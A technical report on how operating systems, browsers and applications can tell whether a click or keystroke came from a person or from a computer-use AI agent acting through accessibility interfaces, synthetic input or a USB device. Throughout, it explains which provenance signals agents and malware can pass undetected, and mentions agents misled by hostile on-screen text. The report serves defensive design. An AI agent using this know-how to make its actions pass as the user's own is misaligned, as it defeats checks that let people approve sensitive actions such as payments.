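# User-presence and input-provenance checks for computer-use agents that operate through accessibility interfaces

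## Why software treats input as the user's, and what a check can prove

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out a person's instructions by reading and operating the graphical interfaces of other programs, using the same windows, menus and buttons the person would have used. User-presence and input-provenance checks are how an operating system or application finds out where an action came from and whether a human was behind it. They matter most when a click has effects that are hard to undo, such as sending money or giving another program access to private files. These checks are difficult because many agents act through interfaces built for disabled users, and there are good reasons, some of them legal, for software to treat input from those interfaces as the user's own.

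*A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's Operator, Anthropic's computer-use tool and Microsoft Copilot as computer-use agents. Such an agent receives the screen as an image, a structured description of its contents, or both, then plans a step and clicks, scrolls or types. These actions are synthetic input, meaning mouse, touch or keyboard events that software creates. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) compares the graphical interface with two alternatives: the application programming interface (API), through which one program calls another's functions directly, and the command line. APIs are more reliable, but somebody has to write a tool for each new function, and the command line brings the risk of injected commands. Nearly every program that people use already has a graphical interface.

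Assistive technology is software or hardware that lets a disabled person use a device. A screen reader speaks the contents of a window aloud. Switch control lets someone who can press only one button step through the elements of a screen and select one, and voice control turns speech into commands. According to *A11y Attacks* (Jang, Song and colleagues, 2014), all these tools turn a person's input into requests to other programs, or turn those programs' output into a form the person can perceive.

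Assistive technology needs more than pixels to read and operate other programs, so operating systems provide an accessibility interface. Through it, each program exposes an accessibility tree, a structured list of its interface elements with their roles, names, values and available actions. A screen reader can learn from the tree that an element is a button named "Send". It can also request a semantic action, such as "press", which activates the element's function without any mouse or keyboard event.

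Microsoft has offered an accessibility interface since Windows 95, according to its *Windows Accessibility API overview*. The interface's design does not restrict it to disabled users. Microsoft's *Glossary (Windows Accessibility features)* defines a client as any program that uses the interface to access, identify or manipulate what is on the screen, and an agent fits that definition as well as a screen reader does. *Tactile* (2026), a software layer for agents tested on the Mac, combines screenshots and text recognition with the accessibility tree, so that an agent can address a button as an object with a state and a set of actions instead of aiming at a point on the screen.

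### How a session came to stand for its user

A desktop operating system checks who is at the machine once, at login. Programs started after that run with the user's permissions, and software treats an input event that reaches a window as the user's because the login established whose session it is. For a long time, forging a click gained a program little, because a program running under someone's account could already read that person's files and send mail in their name.

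Microsoft defended the arrangement after a white paper described "shatter attacks", in which an ordinary program gains the powers of a more privileged one by sending messages to its window. In *Information About Reported Architectural Flaw in Windows* (2002), Microsoft conceded that the attack worked but blamed the privileged service, because services on the same interactive desktop were by design peers that could make requests of one another.

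That defence weakened as operating systems began to give programs fewer powers than the user and to ask for consent before a sensitive step. Users usually consent by clicking. Jang and colleagues pointed out that a program that can generate clicks can therefore generate consent, because the mechanism assumes that input always results from a user's action, and the accessibility interface makes that assumption false.

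According to Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero (2026), any process on a user's desktop could control any other's windows before Windows Vista. Vista gave each process an integrity level and blocked most messages from a lower level to a higher one. This stopped forged clicks, but it also blocked screen readers, so a blind user could neither hear the contents of an administrator's window nor press its buttons. Microsoft then created UI Access, a process flag that lifts many of these restrictions for assistive technology. Windows starts a process with this flag without showing a consent prompt, since the user may need that process to answer the prompt.

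Microsoft and Chromium also give accessibility software this standing as a matter of stated policy. Microsoft's *Security Considerations for Assistive Technologies* explains that assistive technology can "drive" other applications based on the user's input, so the system must trust it and let it run with special privileges. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for the Accessibility Tree*, written for developers of the browser engine behind Chrome, state that driving the browser through accessibility actions is not a vulnerability, because accessibility software needs control "at the same level as a person using Chrome".

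Regulators have also asked for this. The Section 508 rules, which cover technology that the US federal government buys or uses, require applications to let assistive technology execute the available actions on their interface elements (text reproduced in Corada's *502 Interoperability with Assistive Technology*). The US Access Board, which drafted the rule, called it widespread industry practice in an explanation that Corada also reproduces. An older edition of the European accessibility standard, reproduced in GPII's *Execution of available actions*, imposes the duty only "when permitted by security requirements". A note lists intelligence work, cryptology for national security and military command as examples of systems that may shut out external software, and a bank's systems resemble none of these. A second note is more useful to a bank because it says that assistive technologies may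 have to maintain the same level of security as the platform's standard input. Designers should check the wording in the current edition, EN 301 549 V4.1.1, which was published online on 2 September 2026 (Irish National Disability Authority, 2026).

Software also treats accessibility input as the user's because handling both kinds of input the same way saves engineering work. In the systems that Jang and colleagues examined (Windows 8.1, Ubuntu 13.10, iOS 6 and Android 4.4), the standard buttons and text fields handled real input and accessibility requests through the same channels. On Android, a finger tap and an accessibility request both ended in the same function, `performClick()`. Developers who used the standard elements got support for assistive technology without extra work. But by default every assistive program could access every element, and developers who wanted a different policy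 usually had to build custom elements. Those versions are long out of date, but any new check faces the same trade-off, because whatever separates accessibility input from ordinary input also creates a way to treat disabled users worse.

### Four claims that a check might support

Jang and colleagues held that handling accessibility input securely comes down to validating whether the input is truly from the user. They wanted the assistive technology, the operating system and the application each to do this. The assistive technology has to check because a voice-control program must be able to operate everything, and only that program can determine whether the voice was a person's. The operating system has to check because some assistive programs are untrustworthy. The application has to check because only it has the context needed to determine what its own buttons do.

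The three places remain sensible, but the question of whether input is "truly from the user" is too coarse for an agent. When an agent presses a button on its user's instructions, the user did not press it, but the press may be exactly what the user wanted. We can divide the question into four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it establishes | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
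| Input provenance | Which device or program produced an input or action | After a remote-support call, the computer's records attribute a change of settings to the support program and not to the keyboard |
| User presence | Some human physically acted at the device at that moment | Someone touches the contact on a security key plugged into a laptop; any finger will do |
| User verification | The human who acted is the enrolled account holder | A phone unlocks on its owner's fingerprint |
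| Approval of a particular action | A person agreed to this action, with these details | A customer reads the amount on a shop's card terminal and confirms it |

Each claim can be true while the next is false. Input from a physical keyboard, for example, need not come from a person. *HIDAgent* (2026) describes a toolkit in which an agent runs on a separate control computer and operates the target machine as an external input device, of the same standard class as keyboards and mice. If the target's records attribute the keystrokes to an attached device, they are correct even though no person typed them. The paper notes that many systems, including Macs, require explicit permission before a new input device will work. That permission allows the device to send input but doesn't establish who or what is operating it later.

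A presence check is not enough to verify the user when someone else can reach the machine. If a colleague touches the security key at an unlocked laptop, the touch is evidence only that a human was there.

Verification is easily mistaken for approval because giving a fingerprint feels like agreeing. A fingerprint that opens a banking application at 9:00 is good evidence of who was holding the phone then, but no evidence that this person agreed to a transfer at 9:10. Even a fingerprint given at the moment of payment shows only that the account holder responded to something. What they believed they were agreeing to depends on what the device presented to them.

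An approval of one action can also be applied later to something other than what the person approved. An agent may begin a task in a window and finish it through an API or a script. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) warns that a token recording approval in the graphical interface may still be usable after the switch, where the default settings differ. Approval binding is meant to prevent this by cryptographically linking a person's approval to the exact action approved.

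Synthetic input does not prove that the user is absent, either. Someone who works by voice control produces only synthetic input and semantic actions, but is sitting at the device, may well be the account holder, and intends every command. An application that treats software-generated input as proof of absence locks this person out. Mouse movement is not a reliable sign of a person either. When Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues recorded eight blind or low-vision people and eight sighted people doing 60 everyday tasks, the blind and low-vision participants worked mainly from the keyboard and the sighted participants mainly with the mouse. The agents, which point and click by default, behaved more like the sighted group. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 78.3 per cent of the tasks in its default mode and only 41.7 per cent when confined to the keyboard. A check that treated pointing and clicking as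 proof of a person would therefore tend to accept the agent and reject the blind user.

### Three cases, and the claim that matters in each

In the simplest case, an agent does what its user asked, and a provenance check is more useful than a presence check. If an application has reliable information that an agent filled in a form, it can record that, apply a spending limit, and interrupt the user only when something sensitive comes up. Requiring the user to prove their presence at every step, for example with a fingerprint, would add little and defeat the purpose of delegating the task.

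At the sensitive step, the application needs approval of that action, and it cannot rely on the agent to have obtained it. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents into levels of autonomy. At the level below full autonomy, an agent carries out parts of a workflow alone and needs human approval at critical decision points. That approval may take place in the agent's own window. The application then receives a button press that looks the same whether or not anybody approved the action.

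The second case is an authorised agent that makes a mistake or is misled by text on the screen. *TClone* (2026) traces the danger to ambient authority, meaning that an agent often inherits all the privileges of the user or machine it controls, including logged-in websites, stored keys and personal files, whether or not the task requires them. A mistaken plan or a hostile instruction can then do real damage. In the paper's measurements, an unrestricted machine exposed more than 400 system calls (requests that programs make to the core of the operating system), while the observed tasks used roughly a quarter of them.

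For example, a person asks an agent to pay a 240-euro invoice in a banking application. The agent opens the application and enters the payee and the amount. By the time it moves on to the button that sends the money, the form shows 2,400 euros.

Suppose the bank has correctly established three of the four claims: the input came from an agent that the customer installed and authorised, the customer was at the desk to touch a security key when prompted, and a fingerprint confirmed that this was the account holder. The bank can still send ten times the right sum. Only the fourth claim, approval of the particular payment, addresses this error. It helps only if the customer reads the payee and the amount before agreeing, on a display that the agent can neither alter nor operate.

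In the third case, malware holds the same permission as the agent. MITRE ATT&CK's *Abuse Accessibility Features* (2017, last revised May 2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, describes Android malware that uses accessibility features to record what people type or to lay a false login screen over a real one. Checking whether a program has permission to use the accessibility interface does not distinguish this malware from the agent, because both have it.

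This case requires more specific provenance than the first. A label that marks an action only as "accessibility input" would not distinguish the malware from the agent or the user's screen reader. The operating system has to identify the individual program in a way that another program cannot imitate.

A presence check adds protection here that it did not add in the second case. Jang and colleagues observed that malware can wait for a pause in physical keystrokes and mouse movement, conclude that the user has left, and then act. Requiring a touch stops this attack. User verification protects less if it relies on a PIN typed into an ordinary field, because a program that records typing can learn the PIN and enter it later. Malware can also wait until the account holder is about to approve a genuine payment and then change it. If it added a zero to the invoice payment, the form would look exactly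 as it did after the agent's own mistake, so the bank again needs an approval that covers the payee and the amount.

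## How an agent reads a screen and operates it through accessibility interfaces

The evidence a bank can obtain depends on how the agent's action reaches the bank's application. An agent can trigger an interface element's function, create mouse and keyboard events, send commands inside a web browser, or type through a device plugged into the computer. A check on one route does not cover the others, and agents often switch routes mid-task.

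### From the request to the response

OpenAI's developer guide to computer use shows every step in a small example, in which a model makes a visitor badge for Mira on a web page with one text field and one button. The model sends requests to a driver, the code that carries them out, which can read the page, type and click. In response to a read request, the driver returns the page's text and a list of two elements, a text box labelled "Name" and a button labelled "Create badge", each with a short reference. The model then sends requests to type "Mira" into the text box and click the button. The driver passes both requests to the browser, the page displays "Badge ready: Mira", and the program reads that line back before it reports success.

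The developer of this example wrote the list of elements by hand. For a desktop application, the accessibility interface supplies it. Here is how the accessibility tree of a desktop badge form might look after an agent's tool has shortened it:

```
window "Visitor badge" [ref=w1]
  textbox "Name" [ref=r12]  value=""  focused
  button "Create badge" [ref=r13]  enabled  actions: press
  status ""
```

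The agent's tool adds the references in brackets so that the model can pick an element without giving its position on the screen. A screenshot lacks much of the information in such a tree. *Tactile* points out that a screenshot can show the word "Send" without showing whether it belongs to an enabled button or what change would confirm that a press had worked.

Real trees are much larger. When an agent using Tactile scheduled a Zoom meeting, the first screen yielded 52 candidate elements after filtering, and a later one contained 468 with the date picker open. Agent tools therefore condense the tree before the model reads it. In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduced the description of one window in the note-taking program Obsidian from 30,526 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) to 1,237. *Tactile* acknowledges that such filtering can leave out elements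 that matter later, so a bank that displays a warning beside its button cannot assume that the model received it.

### Semantic action or synthetic input

Once the model has chosen the "Create badge" button, the tool can press it with a semantic action or with synthetic input. For a semantic action on Windows, the tool calls `Invoke`, which invokes a control's action, "such as a button click", according to Microsoft's *IUIAutomationInvokePattern::Invoke method (uiautomationclient.h)*. UI Automation, the Windows accessibility interface, relays the call to the application, where the code that represents the button receives a request to "initiate its single, unambiguous action", according to Microsoft's *IInvokeProvider::Invoke method (uiautomationcore.h)*. Neither method takes arguments, so the application receives no screen position or information about who made the request.

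The application must return from the call without waiting for the action to finish. Otherwise, if the button opened a dialog, the calling program would hang until someone closed the dialog. A successful return therefore means only that the application accepted the request, so the agent still has to check whether the badge exists.

To click a button with synthetic input, the tool finds the button's position, moves the pointer there and generates a press and a release. The application receives these mouse events and determines which element is at that point. If a dialog has opened over the button in the meantime, the click lands on the dialog.

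Semantic actions and clicks often end up running the same code inside the application. In the sample code in Microsoft's *IInvokeProvider.Invoke Method*, a control responds to `Invoke` by simulating a mouse-down event, which the application then handles as it would a click. Jang and colleagues found much the same with `performClick()` on Android. A developer who wants to treat semantic actions and clicks differently has to do so in the accessibility code, before the shared code runs.

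### The routes on each platform

| Platform | Semantic action | Synthetic input |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | UI Automation, for example `Invoke` | `SendInput`, or messages to a single window |
| macOS | An action on an AXUIElement, for example `AXPress` | A CGEvent, posted to the general event stream or to one application |
| Linux with X11 | AT-SPI action | X11 events addressed to a window |
| Linux with Wayland | AT-SPI action | Depends on the compositor; no general route into other windows |
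| Android | Node action from an accessibility service | Gesture from an accessibility service |

On Windows, a program passes `SendInput` an array of events. Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)* explains that Windows inserts them into the keyboard or mouse stream in order, without mixing in the user's own events. A post on Microsoft's developer blog calls the function a "backdoor" into the path that device drivers use to report a person's typing and clicking. The application receives the agent's keystrokes as it would the user's, apart from any label that marks them as synthetic. `SendInput` does not release keys that are already down, so a user holding Shift can change what the agent types.

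Windows integrity levels stop an agent from using this method on more privileged programs. When Windows blocks an attempt for this reason, neither the return value nor the error code identifies the cause. An agent that doesn't check the screen afterwards may continue as if its typing had succeeded.

On macOS, a program creates a CGEvent and posts it. According to Apple's *post(tap:)*, the event enters the stream at a location the caller chooses, then passes through any event taps there, which are hooks that let programs watch or change events. Apple also documents a method that posts an event to a specific application. For a semantic action, the agent's tool uses an AXUIElement, the system's handle for an element in another program, and requests an action such as `AXPress`. The application must provide the code that responds. Apple's *Supporting Actions*, a retired guide to an older version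 of the interface, lists three methods for doing this, which return the names of the available actions, describe an action and perform an action.

Linux desktops share one accessibility interface, AT-SPI, but have two display systems. Under the older one, X11, a program can send input to a particular window. Some applications reject such input, according to Cua, which develops Cua Driver, an open-source tool that operates desktops for agents. Under Wayland, the compositor (the program that draws the windows) decides which window receives keyboard input. An agent can't type into a window just by knowing where it is, so Cua Driver refuses to send raw keystrokes to a background window because they could go to the wrong application. It can still use AT-SPI under Wayland, so relying on Wayland to keep agents out restricts forged keystrokes but not semantic actions.

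Xamarin's *AccessibilityNodeInfo.PerformAction Method*, in text adapted from Android's documentation, states that only an accessibility service can perform an action on an element of the tree. The element receives the action and any optional arguments (Microsoft's *View.PerformAccessibilityAction Method*). When an agent fills in a field, those arguments contain the text. Since Android 7.0, an accessibility service that declares the capability can also perform touch gestures at chosen points, which helps with content that has no usable elements. Android has a more general permission, INJECT_EVENTS, for inserting touches and keystrokes into any window, but reserves it for system software. An accessibility service is therefore the practical way for an agent installed as an ordinary app to operate other apps.

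A web browser builds an accessibility tree for each page and passes it to the operating system, so the methods described so far can also work on websites. Chrome and related browsers also accept commands through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, which developers use to inspect and test pages. Cua Driver uses this protocol to act directly on the page's document object model, the browser's internal representation of the page, without bringing the browser to the front. In their written instructions to models, Wang and colleagues recommend looking once for such a connection in the browser that is already running. They warn against starting a separate browser because the user's logins, cookies and tabs exist only in the existing session. An agent that follows this advice works inside the customer's logged-in session at the bank, and its commands bypass the operating system's accessibility interface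 and input stream.

Agents can also send several actions at a time. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model operate the screen by writing short programs, which may contain loops and conditions. Hybrid Computer Use accepts up to 64 steps in one call, including steps that wait for something to appear. In one example, a single call presses a button, waits for an "Export" window, types a file name and presses Enter. The model can therefore plan to press "Yes" before an ordinary "Are you sure?" dialog has opened, so the dialog won't necessarily make it reconsider.

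### Why agents also take screenshots

An accessibility tree contains only what an application's developers have put into it. *HIDAgent* cites surveys that found at least one error in this information on more than 90 per cent of iOS screens, Android screens and web pages. Some visible content, such as a drawing canvas or the picture from a remote desktop, may have no elements in the tree. *Tactile* reports that in the video editor CapCut, an agent could use the tree for menus and dialogs but needed the screen image for the timeline and the handles that trim a clip. Long lists can also be incomplete, because some applications create the elements for a row only when they draw it.

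The tree can also be wrong about what has just happened. In a task that Wang and colleagues recorded in the image editor GIMP, the agent typed "Square" into a field through the accessibility interface, but the tree did not show the new value. A screenshot confirmed that the text was there, and the agent went on to press "OK" through the tree. Cua warns of the opposite error, in which web content and applications built on web technology can report a new value that they have not applied. Cua Driver marks such results as unverifiable and counts a change as confirmed only when it can reliably read the change back. If an agent builds an approval prompt from the tree, either error could make the prompt show the user a different amount from the one the application will use.

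References to elements can also be unreliable, because two buttons can have the same name and the screen keeps changing. An application may destroy an element and create another in its place. Wang and colleagues built two checks into their system. Before each semantic action, it looks up the reference again and does not act if the element is missing, ambiguous or replaced, even if another element has a similar name. Before each click at a screen position, it compares the current arrangement of windows with the one in the last screenshot. If they differ, it does not send the click and returns a new screenshot.

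Cua Driver is stricter when an agent has to rely on a screenshot alone. An optional extension divides the screenshot into labelled regions, and the agent may use it for only one action, within 60 seconds. OpenAI's guide includes a similar precaution in an example where the program allows clicks on only one control. The program checks the control's position when it approves the click and again immediately before clicking, because the page may have moved in between.

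These guards protect the agent from pressing the wrong element, but they protect less well against the invoice error, in which the amount changed from 240 to 2,400 euros before the agent pressed "Send". The button would be the same element in the same place, so both guards that Wang and colleagues describe would allow the press. Detecting the change requires comparing the payment's contents with what the user approved.

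### What accessibility access adds to an agent's performance

There is now fair evidence that accessibility interfaces make agents cheaper and somewhat more successful. Hybrid Computer Use lets a model choose among code and command-line tools, the accessibility interface, and screenshots with mouse and keyboard input. Wang and colleagues tested how much each part contributes on 361 tasks from OSWorld 1.0, a set of everyday jobs on a Linux desktop. They ran GPT-5.4 three times in each configuration, with a limit of 100 steps per task, and used Cua Driver for comparison.

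| Configuration | Mean score (%) | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 65.59 | 28.60 |
| Without screenshots and mouse or keyboard input | 66.08 | 32.16 |
| Without the accessibility interface | 62.79 | 33.28 |
| Without the written instructions | 64.00 | 33.47 |
| Cua Driver | 62.30 | 40.74 |

Removing the accessibility interface lowered the score in all three runs, by 2.79 points on average. Removing screenshots and ordinary input made no clear difference to the score, since the full system did better in two runs and worse in the third, but the agent needed more steps. The agent probably did about as well without screenshots because many of the applications were office programs with fairly complete accessibility trees. The result may not hold for a video editor.

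On OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 longer workflows, Hybrid Computer Use's advantage over Cua Driver was smaller than the headline figure. Both used GPT-6 Astra and cost about 10 dollars per task. Hybrid Computer Use earned 72.37 per cent of the available credit against 68.82 per cent for Cua Driver, and completed 32.4 per cent of tasks in full against 31.5 per cent, a difference of one task. Hybrid Computer Use also did better on other systems, most clearly on Windows, where GPT-5.4 scored 80.86 per cent on 111 tasks with it and 71.89 per cent with Cua Driver. On the Mac, GPT-5.4 completed 25 of 28 tasks with Hybrid Computer Use and 24 with Cua Driver.

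The most useful result for designing a check is that models given the same two desktop tools chose differently between them. GPT-5.4 used the accessibility tool for 80 per cent of its calls to the two tools, Grok 4.7 for 68 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash for 51 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5 used screenshots and ordinary input for 94 per cent. An application that watches only for semantic actions would therefore catch most of what one agent does and little of what another does, and a change of model could change how much it catches. In roughly 30 per cent of the tasks in which GPT-5.4, Gemini or Grok used the screenshot tool, they used it only to look at the screen and acted through the accessibility interface.

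Tactile tries the accessibility tree first, then text it recognises in the screenshot, then the screenshot as a whole. On tasks modelled on macOSWorld, a Mac benchmark, adding Tactile to OpenAI's Codex agent raised the share of tasks completed within 100 steps from 41.1 to 50.0 per cent. The share rose from 45.2 to 55.3 per cent where the important elements had usable accessibility information, and from 27.8 to 33.3 per cent where they did not.

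*Tactile* also reports gains for four agents on 96 tasks, but these numbers deserve less weight. Codex went from 38.5 to 50.0 per cent, Claude Code from 33.3 to 43.8, OpenCode from 33.3 to 40.6 and Goose from 41.7 to 43.8. For each task, the "with Tactile" figure takes the best result from three settings, including the baseline without Tactile, so the score could not have fallen. Some of the rise may come from having more attempts. The paper calls the figure an upper bound and gives no estimates of uncertainty.

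### Working in a window the user is not watching

An agent that moves the real pointer interferes with its user's work. Cua Driver avoids this by working in the background unless the agent requests otherwise. It does not move the real pointer or the target window, or change which application is in front, and it draws a separate cursor for the agent.

The agent first tries a semantic action, which needs no pointer. If that does not work, it can send a click or keystroke to the target window alone, using window messages on Windows and events limited to one application on macOS. For a web page, it can use the DevTools Protocol. If all else fails, it can bring the window to the front for a single action and then restore the previous application. Games and programs that draw their own interface, such as the 3D editor Blender, need this last method. Hybrid Computer Use prioritizes finishing the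 action and takes over the foreground whenever necessary.

In Cua's tests of background operation, the tool passes only if it either changes the target application's state without changing the keyboard focus, window order, real pointer position or foreground application, or refuses with the correct error. It fails if it reports success and nothing changed.

Background operation weakens any check that treats recent keyboard activity as a sign of consent. Suppose the bank's customer is writing an email while an agent fills in the payment form in a window behind it. The customer is present and typing on a physical keyboard, but may not have looked at the form. Requiring the bank's window to be in front when someone presses "Send" would not help much, because the same tool can bring the window forward just long enough to press the button.

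### An agent that arrives as a keyboard

Unlike the routes described so far, HIDAgent needs no software installed on the target machine. A control computer receives the target's screen through a video cable and sends commands to a microcontroller, which the target recognises as a USB keyboard and mouse. The parts cost less than 30 dollars.

This agent has no accessibility tree and must find every element in screenshots. A USB mouse reports movement, not position, so the toolkit pushes the pointer into a corner of the screen, moves it by known amounts and measures in the screenshots how far it went. It pauses between commands, for example for 0.1 seconds, because the target devices did not handle input reliably when it arrived faster than a person could produce it. The pauses also remove one crude sign of automation.

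The required setup varies by target device. On an iPhone, the user has to turn on two accessibility settings, AssistiveTouch and Full Keyboard Access. On Android, the user has to grant permission to mirror the screen. Macs and Windows computers displayed a keyboard setup window that could be dismissed or ignored. With two different models in control, the toolkit completed some steps of simple tasks on all four systems but struggled on large, high-resolution screens. These were informal trials without success rates, so they show that an agent can operate these systems this way but provide little evidence of how well it performs.

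A check on accessibility permissions doesn't apply here, because no program on the target has requested any. Refusing unfamiliar keyboards would lock out both the agent and disabled people who use the same route. Many switch devices and alternative keyboards connect as ordinary keyboards. One of HIDAgent's prototypes turns the captured screen into an accessible web page on the control computer, so that a blind person can operate a public kiosk or a friend's phone with their own screen reader.

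## What an input event reveals about its source

An application usually receives more information about a click than its position. Depending on the platform, the event may also include a mark for synthetic input, the ID of the device that produced it, or the ID of the process that posted it. A bank could use such a label to distinguish its customer's press of "Send" from the agent's, if the label is present and the agent cannot forge it. These labels are more useful for detecting some kinds of software than for confirming that a person acted, because a press with no mark may still have come from an agent.

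### The missing checks of 2014

Most software assumes that "input comes from the user", as Jang and colleagues put it in the slides for their 2014 study. They tested this assumption on Windows, Ubuntu, iOS and Android and reported twelve attacks, one of them already public, that got past protections such as consent prompts and the barriers between apps. None of the four platforms gave applications a precise way to tell hardware input from accessibility input.

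According to Jang and colleagues, Ubuntu and iOS made no check at the operating-system level. Windows used integrity levels, but most programs ran at the same level and could therefore control one another. Android required the user to enable each accessibility service but placed no further limits on it. Of the three voice-control programs in the study, only one, on a Motorola phone, tried to recognise its owner's voice, and it accepted a recording of that voice.

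The missing application check could expose passwords in Windows. Password boxes had a button that revealed the typed password, and its code could not distinguish a real click from a synthetic one. Malware could therefore press the button and read the password from a screenshot, even though Windows blocked access to the same text through the accessibility interface.

On Ubuntu, pressing Ctrl-C in a password field copied nothing, because the code for that shortcut contained a check that prevented copying. The equivalent accessibility request ran different code without the check and copied the password to the clipboard. A developer who adds a source check only to the code that handles clicks can make the same mistake.

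In iOS 7, Apple removed the weaknesses behind one of Jang and colleagues' iPhone attacks. On Linux, Wayland closed X11's general route into other programs' windows, although AT-SPI still works. Android added a way to verify input events in 2020 and later began marking accessibility input. Windows has changed less. Its function for looking up the source of an input message was introduced in Windows 8, so it already existed when Jang and colleagues tested Windows 8.1. Their finding still holds because the function does not identify the source precisely.

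### Windows

On Windows, a program can install a low-level hook to inspect keyboard and mouse events before they reach any application. In the data it passes to the hook, Windows marks events injected by software with the flag `LLKHF_INJECTED` for keys and `LLMHF_INJECTED` for the mouse. It sets another flag if the injecting program ran at a lower integrity level.

The ordinary message a window receives for a key press does not include these flags. To read them, the bank's application would have to install a hook that captures the customer's typing in every program. Many keyloggers work the same way, so security software might reasonably treat the application as suspicious.

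`GetCurrentInputMessageSource` is less intrusive. An application calls it while handling an input message, and Windows returns the type of device and an identifier for the message's origin. Microsoft defines four values for the origin:

- *Unavailable* means that Windows has not identified the source.
- *Hardware* covers input from a physical device, and also input injected by a program with UIAccess, the flag that Windows gives to assistive technology.
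- *Injected* covers input that a program without UIAccess sent through `SendInput`.
- *System* covers input that Windows itself injected.

Windows labels keystrokes as injected when an agent sends them through `SendInput` without UIAccess, which reveals that software sent them. If the same agent has UIAccess, Windows reports identical keystrokes as hardware input. The label depends on whether the program has UIAccess, so the bank cannot use it to find out whether the customer typed the amount.

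Microsoft's description of the hook flags contains no such exception for UIAccess, so the two labels may differ for the same keystroke. Developers should test either label with the assistive programs their customers use before relying on it.

Some input from people at their own keyboards is also marked *injected*. Programs that remap keys, such as for someone who cannot reach the Control key, often intercept the physical keystroke and send a replacement through `SendInput`. Many remote-support programs do something similar with a technician's typing. The label is correct in both cases because software created the event, but a person caused it by pressing a key a few milliseconds earlier.

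Clicks that an agent sends straight to one window, as Cua Driver can do in the background, reveal less about their source. According to Microsoft, when a program injects input with `SendMessage`, the device type is unavailable until that call returns. Windows also reports "unavailable" for messages it generates itself, such as an instruction to redraw a window, so an application that treated this value as a sign of an agent would raise false alarms.

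### macOS and Linux

A CGEvent on the Mac has fields for the process ID, user ID and group ID of the program that posted it, a source state, and up to 64 bits of data that the program can set freely. Both the receiving application and an event tap can read these fields.

These fields can help a developer recognise a cooperating program. An agent could put an agreed number in the free space, and the bank's application could look for it. The fields are weak evidence when a program is designed to hide, because the program that posts an event chooses its source state, and one of the choices is the state that macOS keeps for hardware. An event tap between that program and the application can also alter events. The process number is the most informative field, since it can lead to a particular program, but its absence does not prove that someone physically pressed a key.

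On Linux with X11, each event has a field called `send_event`, which the display server sets when one program sends the event directly to another's window. Cua reports that some applications reject forged input, and they can use this field to detect it. The field is not set for input that arrives through XTEST, a testing extension that feeds keystrokes into the normal input stream. Under Wayland, the compositor delivers all keyboard and pointer events, and the standard events have no field for their origin, so an application has to rely on the compositor to filter them.

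### Android's verified events

Android has the most careful of these mechanisms. Since version 11, released in 2020, an app can check whether an input event is genuine by passing it to the operating system through the `verifyInputEvent` function (Android, 2020). Android's *Add verifyInputEvent api to InputDispatcher*, the code change that introduced the function, shows how the input dispatcher, the part of Android that delivers events to windows, attaches a 32-byte signature to an event. The signature is an HMAC, a checksum that depends on a secret key, so a program without the key cannot produce a valid one. If the signature does not match the event, the function returns nothing.

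If it matches, the app receives a shorter copy of the event that contains only the data the system can verify. Android's *VerifiedInputEvent* reference page calls this "the original event data that first came from the system". The copy always includes the device number, device class, time and display. For a key press, it also includes the key, any modifier keys such as Shift, and the number of repeats. For a touch, it adds the position of the first finger, the time the touch began and the state of any buttons.

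This protects the app from forged events and from events altered after the dispatcher sent them. If an advertising library inside the banking app creates a touch event to press a button, that event has no valid signature. Verification is also useful when one component passes an event to another as evidence that a touch took place. An app that receives its events straight from the system gains less, which probably explains the advice in Android's *VerifiedMotionEvent* documentation that most applications do not need the class.

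The verified copy does not identify the program behind an injected event or record what was on the screen, and the bank would want both facts. A verified touch at a certain point is good evidence that the dispatcher delivered a touch there, but only the banking app can determine whether the form showed 240 or 2,400 euros at that moment.

Verification also covers a few flags, which from the beginning included two that indicate whether another window fully or partly covered the app's window. Malware that draws a false screen over the bank's real one cannot remove those flags from a verified touch without invalidating it.

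A flag added later to Android's source code marks an event as "generated or modified by accessibility service", and verification covers this flag for key events. In a copy of the code kept by the e Foundation, which develops a variant of Android, verification also covers it for touches. When an agent installed as an accessibility service makes a gesture, an app that can read the flag has signed confirmation that an accessibility service was involved. Developers would need to confirm that ordinary apps can read the flag on every Android version they support before relying on it.

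Because the flag's definition includes the words "or modified", a flagged touch may still have come from a person. Some assistive features alter a person's touches before passing them on, for example to help someone with a tremor, and those touches qualify for the same flag as a gesture that an agent generated. The flag only separates assisted input from unassisted input, so a bank that refused all flagged touches would block some disabled customers as well as the agent.

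Android defines a flag for key events from a trusted part of the system, and a comment in its code still describes such an event as one that "is known to come from the user". The flag can show that no ordinary app forged the key press, but not that a person pressed the key, since the keyboard could be, for example, a microcontroller programmed to send keystrokes.

### Trusted events in the browser

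Every event on a web page has an `isTrusted` property. Under the DOM standard, it is true when the browser dispatched the event and false when a script on the page dispatched it with `dispatchEvent()`. A script that calls a button's `click()` method also produces a click whose `isTrusted` is false. Scripts can read the property but not change it.

The `isTrusted` property reliably distinguishes events dispatched by the browser from events dispatched by the page's own scripts. If a hostile advertisement on a shopping site tries to fake a click on "Buy", the shop's code can detect it. But a trusted event doesn't have to come from a person, because the browser dispatches trusted events for anything that reaches it as input. This includes keystrokes from `SendInput` or an external device, and mouse events that a tool sends through Chrome DevTools Protocol input commands. When a screen reader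 presses a button through the accessibility interface, the browser dispatches the click, so that click also fits the definition of a trusted event.

Agents that work inside the page can produce trusted or untrusted events. A tool connected through the DevTools Protocol may send a mouse press, which produces a trusted event, or run a script that calls `click()`, which produces an untrusted one. The bank's website would then receive different kinds of event from the same agent, and the difference would not indicate whether the customer wanted the payment.

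User activation is a related signal that browsers use to stop pages from opening pop-ups or going full screen unprompted. A trusted mouse press, touch or key press (except for a few keys such as Escape) activates the page, and its scripts may then use these restricted features for at most a few seconds. A page can check its own state through `navigator.userActivation`.

User activation does not establish that a user is present, because synthetic input that produces trusted events also activates the page. Activation is also only loosely tied to any particular action. If the customer clicks "Show balance" and a script opens a pop-up two seconds later, the browser allows the pop-up because of that click.

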